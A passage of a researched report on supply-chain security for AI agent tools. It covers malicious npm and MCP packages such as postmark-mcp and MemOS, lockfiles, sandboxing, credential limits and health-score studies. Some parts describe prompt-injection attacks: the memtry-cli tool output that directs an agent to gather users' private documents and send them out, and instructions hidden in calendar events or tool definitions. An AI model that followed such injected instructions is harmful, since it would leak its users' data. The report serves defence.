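Checking the whole tool might also have missed the change. The tool kept the same definition and still replied that it had sent the email, so neither a hash of the definition nor ProbeID would have detected the change. Comparing the package with Postmark's code on GitHub would have shown the extra line. The easiest check was to look on Postmark's website for a link to the npm package. Postmark now advises customers not to use any package described as Postmark's that is missing from its documentation.

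A seven-day cooldown would have helped for most of the time the package was on npm, blocking the whole package until 22 September and version 1.0.16 until 24 September. The package was gone from npm by 25 September.

Accounts of the damage vary. Koi, the security company that discovered the malicious line, estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It arrived at 300 by assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total. The tool had been public for only two days when it turned malicious. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, warns that a tool can be legitimate for months first, which may be true of others.

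OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), published on 26 September, lists the malicious versions of postmark-mcp under the package's npm name. A scanner can therefore find the package now, but could not while it was available. Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from computers that already had it. Jia and colleagues found a skill that still referred to it in 2026.

### Manifests, lockfiles and audit commands

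Defenders of package checks can reply that most of these gaps exist because agent tools lack records that ordinary software has had for years. If developers listed servers and skills in a manifest and pinned their versions in a lockfile, scanners could check them the way they check packages.

Jia and colleagues propose this for skills. A manifest would list the packages, other skills and services separately, with the source and version of each. A lockfile would record the exact versions and where they came from, since people often copy skills from one repository to another and lose track of the original. An audit command, modelled on `npm audit`, would follow the whole dependency graph and report known vulnerabilities. They also want registries to let authors declare groups of skills that depend on each other. One group of skills about Bitcoin has 140 members, and checking just one would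 reveal little.

Other researchers have designed parts of such a system. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a file called `skill-lock.json` that records each skill's version, its dependencies and what it is allowed to do. It also describes a check for later tampering. *Skilldex* (Saha and Hemanth, 2026) proposes a package manager and registry that score skills from 0 to 100 on how well they follow Anthropic's format. A malicious skill could follow the format perfectly, so the score can't replace an audit.

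Microsoft's Agent Package Manager (APM) already implements the basic idea. It lets a project declare skills and MCP servers in `apm.yml`, then installs them and records the resolved versions in `apm.lock.yaml`, with a hash of the contents where possible. This gives scanners the fixed file name that Majeed and colleagues found missing.

Few projects use the Agent Package Manager so far. In *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager*, Lapprakobkit, Tokumasu and colleagues (2026) found 126 public GitHub projects that used it as of June 2026. Only 14 of them (11.1%) declared any MCP servers. In 78 projects (61.9%), developers also maintained skills or other agent files by hand, so the manifest did not cover everything the agent used.

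Developers also rarely changed the manifests after creating them. About 84% of the manifests had three commits or fewer, and later changes more often added a dependency than updated a version. APM is new, so some of these projects had little time to make changes. But if this pattern continues, lockfiles will keep projects on old, flawed versions of skills, as they do with packages.

Registries have adopted only some of these measures. The official MCP registry ties every server's name to a GitHub account or a web domain, which makes it harder to publish under someone else's name. According to Kraishan, 73.1% of its version records list the packages that make up the server, but the registry still has no place for tool definitions. Jia and colleagues report that a tool from Vercel Labs can install, update and remove skills, but they conclude that existing skill managers lack a systematic way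 to handle dependencies or warn about vulnerable ones.

Manifests would help most with skills and local servers whose authors have little reason to hide what they use. They would need enforcement, because authors already leave most optional fields empty. A registry could refuse a skill whose instructions install a package that its manifest doesn't list, and SkillDepAnalyzer is probably accurate enough to find likely cases for a person to review. The MCP registry could store a hash of each tool definition, and hosts could warn users when a server returns a definition that doesn't match.

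Remote servers would remain difficult to assess, because an operator could publish a complete list of packages and run different ones, and users could not compare the two. A lockfile would also have given only limited protection against postmark-mcp. Someone who had locked version 1.0.15 would have kept a harmless copy, but anyone who first installed the server after 17 September would probably have locked the malicious version.

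## Limit what a compromised tool can do

Every way of assessing packages misses some attacks, so even a careful owner may install a malicious release. An owner can prepare by working out what a tool could reach if one of its packages were malicious, then removing any access the tool doesn't need. Security engineers call this principle least privilege.

Attacks in 2026 got past several of the checks described so far. On 4 August, attackers took over the account of the maintainer behind keyv and cacheable, two families of npm packages. Three of the affected packages together have more than 500 million weekly downloads, according to Raj's *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*. OSV's *MAL-2026-11558* (2026) reports that the attackers released their code through the project's own build system, so the malicious versions had valid signed provenance. Malware scanning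 can fail too. Aikido's *A Shai-Hulud npm payload came back 111 days later* describes a known worm that someone republished on npm after almost four months.

The reasoning behind confinement fits in one line:

expected loss = probability of a compromise × damage if it happens

Assessing packages makes a compromise less likely, and confining the tool reduces the damage if one happens. Confinement works even when nobody knows which package is bad, and it helps against old flaws as well as malicious releases. An attacker who exploited the flaw in package A would get only what the calendar server could reach.

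### Blocking install scripts

An npm package can include scripts that npm runs during installation, for example to compile part of the package for the user's computer. Attackers like these scripts because they run even if the program never uses the package. GitHub called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026).

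npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts by default. The change came with version 12 on 8 July 2026, as Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a project now has to allow such scripts explicitly, including the automatic compiling of packages that have no script of their own. The project's own scripts still run. pnpm made a similar change in January 2025, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. Anyone still using an older version of npm can add `ignore-scripts=true` to its configuration file.

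This default would have stopped some of the year's largest attacks. The August attack grew into a worm that spread to hundreds of packages, and OSV's *MAL-2026-11658* (2026) reports that every poisoned release ran its code from an install script. In June, somebody used a former contributor's account to republish 143 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building agents. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* found that the attacker's only change was to add a dependency that downloaded and ran a trojan during installation. With scripts blocked, the trojan would probably never have reached the computer.

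Attackers still use install scripts. *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (Daws, 2026) describes a malicious release that relied on one in October, three months after npm changed its default.

Earlier in the year, GitHub warned in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) that a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository could run code even with scripts turned off, because it can contain a settings file that makes npm start a different program in place of Git. GitHub added the option `--allow-git=none` to refuse these dependencies and expected to make it the default in npm version 12.

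A more basic limitation for agent tools is that `npx` starts a server immediately after installing it, so malicious code in any package the server loads will run moments later anyway. The LiteLLM malware, for example, ran when Python started or loaded the package.

### The MemOS compromise

MemOS is an open-source framework that gives AI agents a long-term memory. In *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, Zanki (2026) reported on 23 September that attackers had put a program for stealing developers' secrets into two MemOS packages. These were the Python library MemoryOS and an npm plugin that connects MemOS to OpenClaw, a program for running agents.

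The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) quotes StepSecurity's analysis of the plugin. The plugin normally looks up relevant memories before the agent processes a prompt. The malicious versions started the credential stealer sckit when the agent's gateway started and at each memory lookup. They gave sckit the agent process's environment variables, which often include API keys, and at each lookup they also gave it the user's prompt. The Python version started sckit as soon as a program imported the library.

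Antipov (2026) points out in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that blocking install scripts would therefore have made no difference. Antipov adds that a reviewer who checked only those scripts could have missed the malware, and that both packages had a long record of ordinary releases. MemOS was also popular, with about 11,500 GitHub stars according to 林 (2026) in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*.

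A seven-day cooldown would have kept the malicious versions out, because the registries had removed them by 28 September. The other measures could have helped by limiting what a program can read, use or contact once it is running.

### Containers

A container is an isolated environment with its own files and processes. To use one for an MCP server, an owner replaces the `npx` command in the configuration file with a command that starts the container. The server can then access the user's folders only if the owner shares them, and anything that runs during installation can also stay inside the container.

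sckit searched the home directory for SSH keys, cloud credentials and publishing tokens. In a container without those files, it would not have found them. But the MemOS plugin ran inside the agent's own process, so the owner would have had to put the whole agent in the container. sckit would still have received the prompts and any API keys the agent was using. An MCP server is easier to confine because it runs as a separate program and can have a container to itself.

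Containers would also help against the package described in Xygeni's *SkillLeak, Browser Credential Theft via MCP Skill*. The package had 71 versions and a harmless install script, but included a skill that decrypted every password saved in the user's Chrome or Edge browser. If the agent had run that skill in a container without the browser's files, the skill would have had no saved passwords to decrypt.

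A container around the server doesn't confine the agent, however. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-10736* (2026), the npm package memtry-cli installed an MCP server with a tool whose output instructed the agent to search the user's folders for chat histories, CVs and financial documents, then submit what it found through the server's other tools. The server never had to open a file itself. To stop this, the owner would have to restrict the agent's access to files or require approval before tool calls.

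### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A tool that connects to an online account needs a credential, and whoever steals the credential can do whatever it permits. Trend Micro lists GitHub and npm tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords among the targets of one 2026 campaign. Datadog Security Labs traced how attackers moved from project to project that spring, using credentials stolen from one to get into the next.

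A narrow credential permits only what the tool needs. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without revealing their password. The owner of the calendar server could let it read events but not change them or open mail.

Short-lived credentials reduce the time a thief has to use them. They help less when malware acts immediately. In the attack on the Python package elementary-data, Trend Micro found that the malicious code used cloud credentials on the spot to collect more secrets. OAuth access tokens often expire within an hour or so, but many servers also store a refresh token that can obtain new ones for months. If a malicious package can read the refresh token, the access token's short life hardly matters. A safer design keeps the refresh token in a separate program that gives the server only temporary access.

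In the MemOS case, narrow credentials would have limited what the thieves could do with the agent's keys but would not have protected the prompts.

### Limits on outgoing connections

An attacker can't use stolen data until it leaves the computer. An owner can use a firewall or proxy to limit a tool's connections to the services it needs. Containers normally allow all outgoing connections, so the owner has to set this limit separately.

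Restricting which domains an agent can contact would probably have helped most against the MemOS attack, because sckit sent everything to a single outside domain. Allowing the agent to contact only its model provider and the memory service would have blocked the transfer of both keys and prompts. The restriction has to use a list of allowed domains, since nobody outside the attack could have known in advance which domain to block.

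An attacker can get around such a list by using a service on it. If a tool may contact GitHub, malicious code could upload files to a repository the attacker owns. The postmark-mcp server copied emails to its publisher through Postmark, the service its users had installed it to reach.

### Fewer dependencies

Removing a package also removes everything it brings in. Suppose that each package has a one in 1,000 chance per year of delivering a malicious release to the owner, and that these chances are independent. With *n* packages, the chance of at least one is

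1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each package had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, a server with 77 packages would have about a 7.4% chance of containing at least one compromised package, and a server with 30 would have about a 3.0% chance. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and real attacks often hit many related packages at once. But a developer who replaces a large framework with a few lines of code can avoid a good deal of risk without evaluating any package.

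Developers can also look for packages that do more than their purpose requires. Google's *Capslock* (2023) introduced a program that lists the sensitive operations a Go package can perform, such as opening network connections. A package that only formats dates has no obvious reason to open one. Keeping fewer dependencies would have protected anyone who had tried the MemOS plugin once and left it installed, but not people who wanted the plugin.

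### How well confined MCP servers are

A local server has its user's permissions and, as Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design*, also inherits the process's environment variables. A malicious package inside the server has the same access unless the host or the owner adds restrictions.

In July 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources for remote servers and confirmed 640 working ones on the public internet. A testing program then sent requests to 414 of them and observed the replies. Of these, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

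Many of the 91.8% used a fixed token or key, so they weren't open to everyone. In the one scan that counted open servers, 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Fixed tokens are still a poor substitute for OAuth, since they often give full access and may never expire. Some of the tokens in Padilla's vulnerability reports were predictable or even empty.

The 91.8% is probably also higher than the share among all internet-facing servers. Padilla's method left out servers that answered the opening request with an authentication error, which is how a server that requires OAuth normally responds. And a server that only searches public documentation may not need a login.

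Padilla counted 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls, so a stranger who reached one could do anything the server's account allowed. The tests also flagged 29 of the 414 servers (7%) because a caller could apparently choose where they sent requests. One possible target is the internal service that gives programs on a cloud computer their credentials. Some of this evidence is indirect. In one case, the server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of 0.3, which suggests that it tried the address but doesn't prove that it received anything. Strict limits on outgoing connections would block such requests.

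Padilla did not test local servers, where most of the measures in this section would have to be set up by the owner.

### Why confinement doesn't replace assessment

One objection to limiting access is that a useful tool needs it. A mail tool has to be able to read or send mail, and a container can't distinguish a message sent at the agent's request from one sent by a malicious package. Restrictions also take effort to maintain, and an owner who has to keep adding exceptions may eventually turn the restrictions off.

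This is right, so an owner still has to judge the packages inside a tool that holds valuable access. But not every tool has to meet the same standard. Suppose two versions of the calendar server use the same three packages. One can only read a calendar, and the other also has full access to its owner's mail. Both run in containers and can connect only to the mail and calendar provider.

| | Read-only calendar | Full mail access |
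|---|---|---|
| What malicious code could do | Read the owner's appointments | Read all the mail, write to people as the owner, and reset passwords on other accounts |
| Package A: known flaw in an unused function | Upgrade at the next routine update | Upgrade now, in case the analysis missed a path to the flaw |
| Package B: no changes for five years | Keep it and watch for advisories | Replace it unless somebody still answers bug reports |
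| Package C: released six hours ago | Wait a day | Wait a week and check how the maintainers published it |

Even the read-only version carries some risk, because it returns text to the model. A malicious package could hide instructions in an event's description and get the agent to misuse a different tool that can send mail. The owner should therefore consider everything the agent can do, as well as the server's permissions.

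Stricter checks can only partly make up for greater access. If losing control of the mail account would do 100 times as much damage as leaking the calendar, a mail compromise would have to be 100 times less likely to give the same expected loss. In Santos-Grueiro's sample of past attacks, a one-day cooldown gave only about an eightfold reduction. It would usually be easier to move the mail functions into a separate server with very few packages and require the owner's approval before it sends anything.

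## Do health signals predict insecure tools?

Checking the advisories, lag, maintainers and release records of 77 packages by hand could take days. A health score combines several of these signals into a single number or grade, so an owner can compare packages quickly. The score is useful only if low-scoring tools are less secure, and researchers have started to test this.

### How health scores work

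Most health scores are weighted sums. DepScope, a free service for AI agents, gives a package up to 25 points for maintenance, 25 for security, 20 for popularity, 15 for maturity and 15 for community, according to its *Check Package Health*. The security points depend on known vulnerabilities, their severity and whether patched versions exist. Popularity includes downloads and GitHub stars, maturity includes the package's age and version history, and community includes its maintainers and contributors.

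The weights are a judgement about what matters, and changing them can reverse a comparison. Suppose that packages A and B from the calendar server earned these shares of the available points:

| | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 100% | 0% |
| Popularity | 80% | 50% |
| Security | 40% | 100% |
| Maturity | 100% | 100% |
| Community | 80% | 20% |
| **Score with DepScope's weights** | **78** | **53** |
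| **Score with 60 points for security and 10 for each other signal** | **60** | **77** |

The shares are invented, but they illustrate a real conflict. A has active maintainers and a known flaw, while B has neither. An owner who worries about future flaws would prefer A, and one who worries about known flaws would prefer B. Readers can't tell from the total alone which concern decided the result.

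Ideally, the designer of a score would choose weights by studying which packages later caused harm. Such data is scarce, so Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, asked ten developers to compare nine factors two at a time and converted the answers into weights. Security received 27.7% of the total weight, source code quality 16.4% and project health 14.0%. Reputation, which the index measures by GitHub stars, received 3.7%, less than a fifth of the weight DepScope gives popularity.

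Albrecht and Reitmann call their weights provisional and did not test whether different ones would change the ranking of packages. They compared their index with Scorecard, OpenSSF's automated rating of a project's practices, on 92 popular Python packages. The correlation was 0.396, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The index takes some of its data from Scorecard, which accounts for part of the correlation. A higher correlation would still not show that either score identifies insecure packages.

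### Full marks for packages nobody has examined

In spring 2026, DepScope's pages for three small Python packages connected with MCP (*agentgraph-trust*, *agentoath-mcp-server* and *mcp-security-audit*) gave these results.

| Package | Maintenance (of 25) | Popularity (of 20) | Security (of 25) | Maturity (of 15) | Community (of 15) | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agentgraph-trust | 25 | 0 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 53 | Safe to use |
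| agentoath-mcp-server | 25 | 0 | 25 | 9 | 0 | 59 | Use with caution |
| mcp-security-audit | 20 | 0 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 50 | Safe to use |

The package with the highest total has the least favourable label. No single cut-off could produce these labels, so DepScope must have changed its rules or used something besides the total.

The security column is a bigger problem. All three packages earned full marks because they had no published vulnerabilities, but they also earned no points for popularity, so few people are likely to have looked for any. Without the security score, agentgraph-trust would have 28 of the remaining 75 points, or 37%.

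The maintenance column has a similar weakness. The agentoath-mcp-server package received all 25 points even though it had only one published version. A recent first release shows only that someone was working on the package that week, so it can't establish whether anyone will fix problems in it next year.

### One weak dependency

A score for a whole tool also has to combine the scores of its packages. If 76 packages score 0.9 out of 1 and one scores 0.3, the average is 0.89, barely lower than it would be without the weak package. But a single malicious package can run code with all the server's permissions, so the average can be badly misleading.

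*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, a paper by Bhardwaj, proposes a score for skills that avoids this. It first rates each skill by itself:

own score = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Provenance depends on who published the skill and whether they signed it, and behaviour depends on an analysis of its code. Community covers use, age and reviews, while history covers past security problems. The final score then takes account of every direct and transitive dependency:

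final score = own score × lowest own score among the dependencies

A skill that scores 0.9 and whose weakest dependency scores 0.3 therefore gets a final score of 0.27. That lowers it from the highest of four trust levels, which starts at 0.75, to the second lowest, which starts at 0.25.

This suits the threat of malicious releases, but it makes large tools look bad almost automatically. If each of 77 dependencies had an independent 5% chance of a very low score, the chance that at least one had such a score would be

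1 − (1 − 0.05)⁷⁷ ≈ 98%

The final score would then mostly reflect the number of dependencies. That number matters, but an owner can find it without a complicated formula.

Bhardwaj also reduces a skill's score by about 1% for each day since its last update, which halves the score every 69 days. A skill that began at 0.9 would fall to the lowest level after about 128 days, even if its author had stopped updating it because it was finished.

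The security company Socket caps its scores instead. Its *Package Scores* describes a weighted average for each category, such as maintenance or vulnerabilities, with a cap that serious alerts can lower. One critical alert caps the category at a quarter of the maximum score, before an adjustment for the project's size and popularity. Many minor strengths therefore can't offset a critical alert, but one mediocre package doesn't drastically lower the result either.

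### Kraishan's census of MCP servers

To test whether any of these signals predict insecurity, researchers need a separate measure of which tools are insecure. Kraishan's census provides one for MCP servers. Kraishan collected all 21,643 servers listed in the official registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of them (66.3%). The rest had no usable public repository or yielded no code, so the results may not apply to closed-source servers.

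A program then searched up to 40 files from each repository for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, such as a setting that turns off authentication. It found at least one pattern in 2,183 servers (15.2%) and at least one high-severity pattern in 1,599 (11.1%).

Pattern searches produce many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 414 items by hand. These were 294 alerts, 42 from each of seven kinds of weakness, and 120 files in which the program had found nothing. Only 56% of the alerts were correct. Of the 120 other files, two contained a weakness that the program had missed. Kraishan then corrected the share of servers with each weakness:

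corrected share = share of servers flagged × share of checked alerts that were correct

| Weakness | Severity | Servers flagged | Correct alerts | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without adequate protection | High | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Unpinned or unverified dependency | Low | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | Medium | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
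| Lets input run as a command or code | High | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Has broader permissions than it needs | Medium | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Handles passwords or keys insecurely | Medium | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Passes on the caller's credentials | High | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Hides instructions in a tool definition | High | 0 | – | – |

The correction matters most for command injection, which is about one-sixth as common as the raw alerts suggest. The corrected high-severity rows add up to roughly 7.6% of servers. One person did all the checking, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed.

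Only one row concerns dependencies, and it doesn't count towards the high-severity total because Kraishan rates it as low severity. The other rows cover flaws in the server's own code and settings. The census can therefore show whether servers with signs of good upkeep are better written, but it tests dependency health only indirectly, because a server with excellent code could still have 77 outdated packages.

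### What predicted a severe weakness

Kraishan used a logistic regression to estimate how six visible facts about a server relate to its odds of a high-severity finding. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The model is

log(odds) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ log(1 + stars) + *b*₂ log(1 + files) + *b*₃ log(1 + age) + *b*₄ maintained + *b*₅ archived + *b*₆ licence

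The last three facts are either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). "Maintained" means somebody changed the repository in the past 180 days. The model estimates each fact's effect while holding the other five constant. An odds ratio above 1 means higher odds of a severe finding.

| Fact about the server | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stars (per log unit) | 0.78 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Number of files (per log unit) | 1.94 | 1.81–2.09 |
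| Age (per log unit) | 1.38 | 1.29–1.48 |
| Maintained | 1.22 | 0.89–1.68 |
| Archived | 1.52 | 1.05–2.21 |
| Has a licence | 1.01 | 0.86–1.19 |

Recent maintenance had no reliable effect. Its interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with a small benefit or a moderate harm. This is weak evidence against maintenance because half of the repositories had changed within 16 days of the census, and the wide interval suggests that few servers counted as unmaintained. The result could differ for older software.

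Archiving did predict severe findings. If an active server had a 10% chance of a severe finding, an otherwise similar archived one would have about a 14% chance. This fits the advice to treat an archived repository as a warning, but the interval starts just above 1, so the true effect could be very small.

Code size had the clearest effect. A server with 39 files would have about 2.5 times the odds of being flagged as one with nine. Larger programs have more places for mistakes, but they also have more text in which the scanner can raise a false alarm. Kraishan included size in the model partly for this reason.

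Among otherwise identical servers, the odds of a finding fell by a modest 22% each time the number of stars (plus one) rose by a factor of about 2.7, or one log unit. A server with 1,000 stars would therefore have about a fifth of the odds of one with none. But popular servers also tend to be larger, which raises the odds, and the simple correlation between stars and findings was practically zero.

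Kraishan also divided the servers into ten equal groups by stars and found that severe findings peaked in the second-lowest group, at 18.6%. But 7,156 servers, about half of those scanned, have no stars at all, so the four lowest groups must consist entirely of such servers, and the differences among them can't reflect popularity. This rules out the suggested explanation that servers in the second-lowest group had enough visibility to attract users but not reviewers. The most popular group did have the lowest rate, at 7.5%.

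All six facts together explained very little. The model's pseudo-*R*², which measures how much better it fits than a model that assigns every server the same risk, was only 0.050, where 0 means no improvement. Scanner errors may partly explain this. The regression used uncorrected findings, and comparing 11.1% with 7.6% suggests that about a third of the flagged servers had no real high-severity weakness. Such random errors make a real relationship harder to detect. Still, an owner who judged servers by stars, recent changes and a licence would do only slightly better than guessing.

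An outdated connection method was a much stronger warning sign. Of the 308 servers that declared Server-Sent Events, a transport the protocol has deprecated, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of servers using its replacement, streamable HTTP. Kraishan did not adjust this comparison for age or size, but it is some evidence that neglected technology and insecure settings tend to occur together.

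### Servers that change silently

The census also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Between versions, 4,547 of them (51.1%) changed the description, packages or remote addresses in their registry records. Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes. At least one silent change occurred in 40.6% of these servers.

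Most of these silent changes were probably harmless, since they include rewritten descriptions, which 36.4% of the servers had. The more worrying changes were at 370 servers (4.2%), where the remote address moved to a different host but the server's name stayed the same. A company that switches hosting providers would make this change, but so would an attacker who had taken over the server's listing. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the 370 were malicious.

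Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review at installation could be out of date the same day. These figures cover only the registry's records, which leave out tool definitions, so they probably understate how much the tools changed.

Silent change was a better predictor than maintenance or stars. Among the 6,699 multi-version servers with available code, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). Because this ratio compares odds instead of percentages, if 8% of servers without a silent change had such a finding, the share among servers with a silent change would be about 20%, not 24%.

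The comparison doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that both come from careless development. The number of versions could also explain part of the association, because a server with 50 versions has had more chances to change its description than one with two, and may also have more code. The ratio of 2.96 does not adjust for size, age or the number of versions. The changes are still a useful warning, because anyone can find them by comparing registry records, without reading the source code.

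### Two other studies of MCP servers

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers. Overall, the servers did well on measures of project health, yet 7.2% contained general vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning (instructions to the model hidden in a tool definition). These figures don't show whether the healthiest servers were safer than the others, which an owner choosing between them needs to know.

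The tool poisoning figure also shows how much such results depend on the scanner. At a rate of 5.5%, Kraishan's 14,353 servers would have included about 790 cases, but Kraishan found none. The two studies used different samples and detectors. Kraishan's patterns could have missed disguised instructions, and the other scanner could have mistaken harmless instructions for attacks. A health score might therefore appear to predict insecurity with one scanner but not the other, even on the same servers.

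TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, a study from the security company Trend Micro, covers 9,695 servers. An automated analysis using AI, with manual checks of a random sample, found problems in 5,832 of them. The researchers set aside 3,573 whose only problem was a lack of authentication. The other 2,259 (23.3% of all servers studied) had 4,982 problems in total, including 880 that let a caller reach arbitrary files and 476 that let a caller run commands.

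Servers had about the same average number of problems regardless of their popularity, number of commits, or whether they had a directory's verification badge. TrendAI concludes that none of these signs reliably indicates security.

That agrees with Kraishan's simple comparison, in which stars had almost no correlation with findings. But TrendAI did not separate the effect of popularity from that of code size. When Kraishan did, the benefit of stars was clearer. TrendAI also seems to have calculated its averages only from affected servers. If so, they can't show whether a popular server is less likely to have a problem.

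Commit counts are also a poor measure of maintenance. A project with 100 commits may have had them all two years ago, and a larger total often means more code. TrendAI sells products that inspect traffic between agents and MCP servers, so it benefits if customers stop trusting free signals. The study's result about badges is probably the most useful one for an owner, because directories can award a badge after confirming who owns a server, without testing its code.

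### Why well-watched projects report more flaws

Researchers have studied Scorecard for longer than they have studied MCP servers. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) compared the Scorecard results of 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with the number of vulnerabilities reported in each, in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* A higher score is meant to indicate better security, but each extra point on the ten-point scale was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities.

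The likely explanation is that people examine widely used packages more closely. The packages had an average of 72 million downloads a year, and projects that follow good security practices are often the ones that many companies use and examine. Suppose a famous package has four flaws, of which researchers have found three, and an obscure package has ten, of which they have found one. Counting reports would make the obscure package look three times as safe, although it has more than twice as many flaws.

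Because of this problem, designers of scores disagree about what a record of past flaws means. *Security score factors*, from another security company, Endor Labs, counts severe vulnerabilities in a project's favour if its maintainers have since fixed them. Bhardwaj's formula lowers the history signal for a skill with past vulnerabilities. Both choices make sense, because a fixed flaw is evidence that the code had a serious mistake, but also that people looked for it and repaired it.

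Zahan and colleagues sampled only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so their study could not show whether a high score helps a project avoid vulnerabilities altogether. They also compared each project's current practices with every vulnerability in its history, including those from before it adopted those practices.

They then tried to predict the number of vulnerabilities from individual Scorecard checks. Three of their four models explained 9 to 12% of the variation, and the fourth did slightly worse than always predicting the average. The most informative checks included code review, recent maintenance and the presence of a security policy. But a check can be informative because it identifies popular projects, even if it doesn't make them safer.

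Kraishan and TrendAI scanned every server in the same way, which largely avoided the problem of famous projects getting more scrutiny. Their results are therefore better evidence about obscure tools than any count of published advisories, although a scanner can still make more mistakes in a large project.

### Comparing similar projects

Another way to address the problem is to compare similar projects with different scores. *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security* (Zahan, 2025) did this with 145,817 npm repositories. Zahan first used a model to estimate each repository's chance of having a high Scorecard score, based on its size, age, downloads, contributors, dependencies and most recent commit. Zahan then paired high-scoring repositories with lower-scoring ones that had nearly the same estimated chance.

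This time the better-scoring projects had, on average, 5.2 fewer open vulnerabilities, including flaws in their dependencies. They also installed fixes for vulnerable dependencies 216.8 days sooner and other dependency updates 52.3 days sooner. Unlike Kraishan's census, this study measures dependency health directly, so it is the best evidence that a project's working habits predict the state of its packages.

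This result doesn't show that a high score makes a project safe. A "high" score meant only 3 or more out of 10, because npm projects generally score so low that 3 was enough for the top quarter. The average of 5.2 is also a poor guide to the typical project. In an earlier version of the dataset, repositories had a mean of 16.4 open vulnerabilities but a median of one, so a few projects with very many vulnerabilities strongly affect the average.

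Part of the result may be circular. One of Scorecard's checks counts open vulnerabilities, using the same database as the study. Going from more than nine open vulnerabilities to none raises a project's overall score by at least 0.7 points, a large change when the threshold is 3. Zahan left this check out when testing individual practices. Unless the overall score also excluded it, some of the difference in vulnerabilities results from how the score is calculated.

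The benefits were also uneven. Among the smallest repositories, those with high scores took 146 days longer to install routine updates than similar ones with low scores. Repositories with few downloads showed almost the same pattern. Most MCP servers are small and little known, so the overall average may be least reliable for the projects that agent owners often have to judge.

Reasonable changes in method can even reverse a result. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), an earlier analysis of almost the same repositories, reports that the top-scoring half of projects took 74.7 days longer to install security fixes than the bottom half. The later analysis compared the top quarter with the rest and accounted for how recently somebody had worked on the project. Accounting for recent work makes the later comparison better, but such a large difference between the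 results is a reason not to rely on the exact figure of 216.8 days.

In both analyses, projects that were slow to install routine updates were usually slow to install security fixes too, with a correlation of 0.7. Technical lag is therefore a fair guide to how quickly a project will install the next security fix. However, slower projects had slightly fewer current vulnerabilities, so lag was not a guide to how many a project had. Perhaps busy projects with many dependencies update often but still inherit more published flaws.

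### What a proper test would measure

None of these studies shows whether a tool with unhealthy dependencies is more likely to cause harm, which is what an agent's owner would want to know. Kraishan measured harm only through weaknesses in the servers' own code, and Zahan measured the state of dependencies but not whether an attacker could exploit their flaws. A better test would have to connect dependency health to harm.

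Researchers could draw a random sample of servers from the registry, including those without stars, and install them all on the same day. They would record every package installed, then count its known vulnerabilities and measure its lag and maintenance activity. They would keep these measurements separate from those for the server itself, because an active developer may rely on abandoned packages.

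Security experts would then spend the same amount of time attacking each server in an isolated environment, without seeing its health scores. Equal effort would keep obscure tools from looking safer than they are, as they can when researchers count only reported flaws. For each successful attack, the experts would record whether the cause was the server's code, its settings or a dependency. If health signals predicted only attacks caused by code or settings, they would be signs of a careful developer, and updating a package just to improve the score might achieve little.

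Such a test would be expensive because it would have to cover many servers. If 7.6% of servers have a severe weakness, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 76, and dependencies might cause only some of those. AI could reduce the cost by doing much of the testing, provided that people confirmed its findings and it tested every server equally thoroughly.

The analysis should start with a model that uses only code size, age and popularity. Adding dependency health would be worthwhile if it improved predictions for servers not used to build the model. The researchers could report the results as, for example, how many of the insecure servers an owner would find by examining the lowest-scoring tenth of servers.

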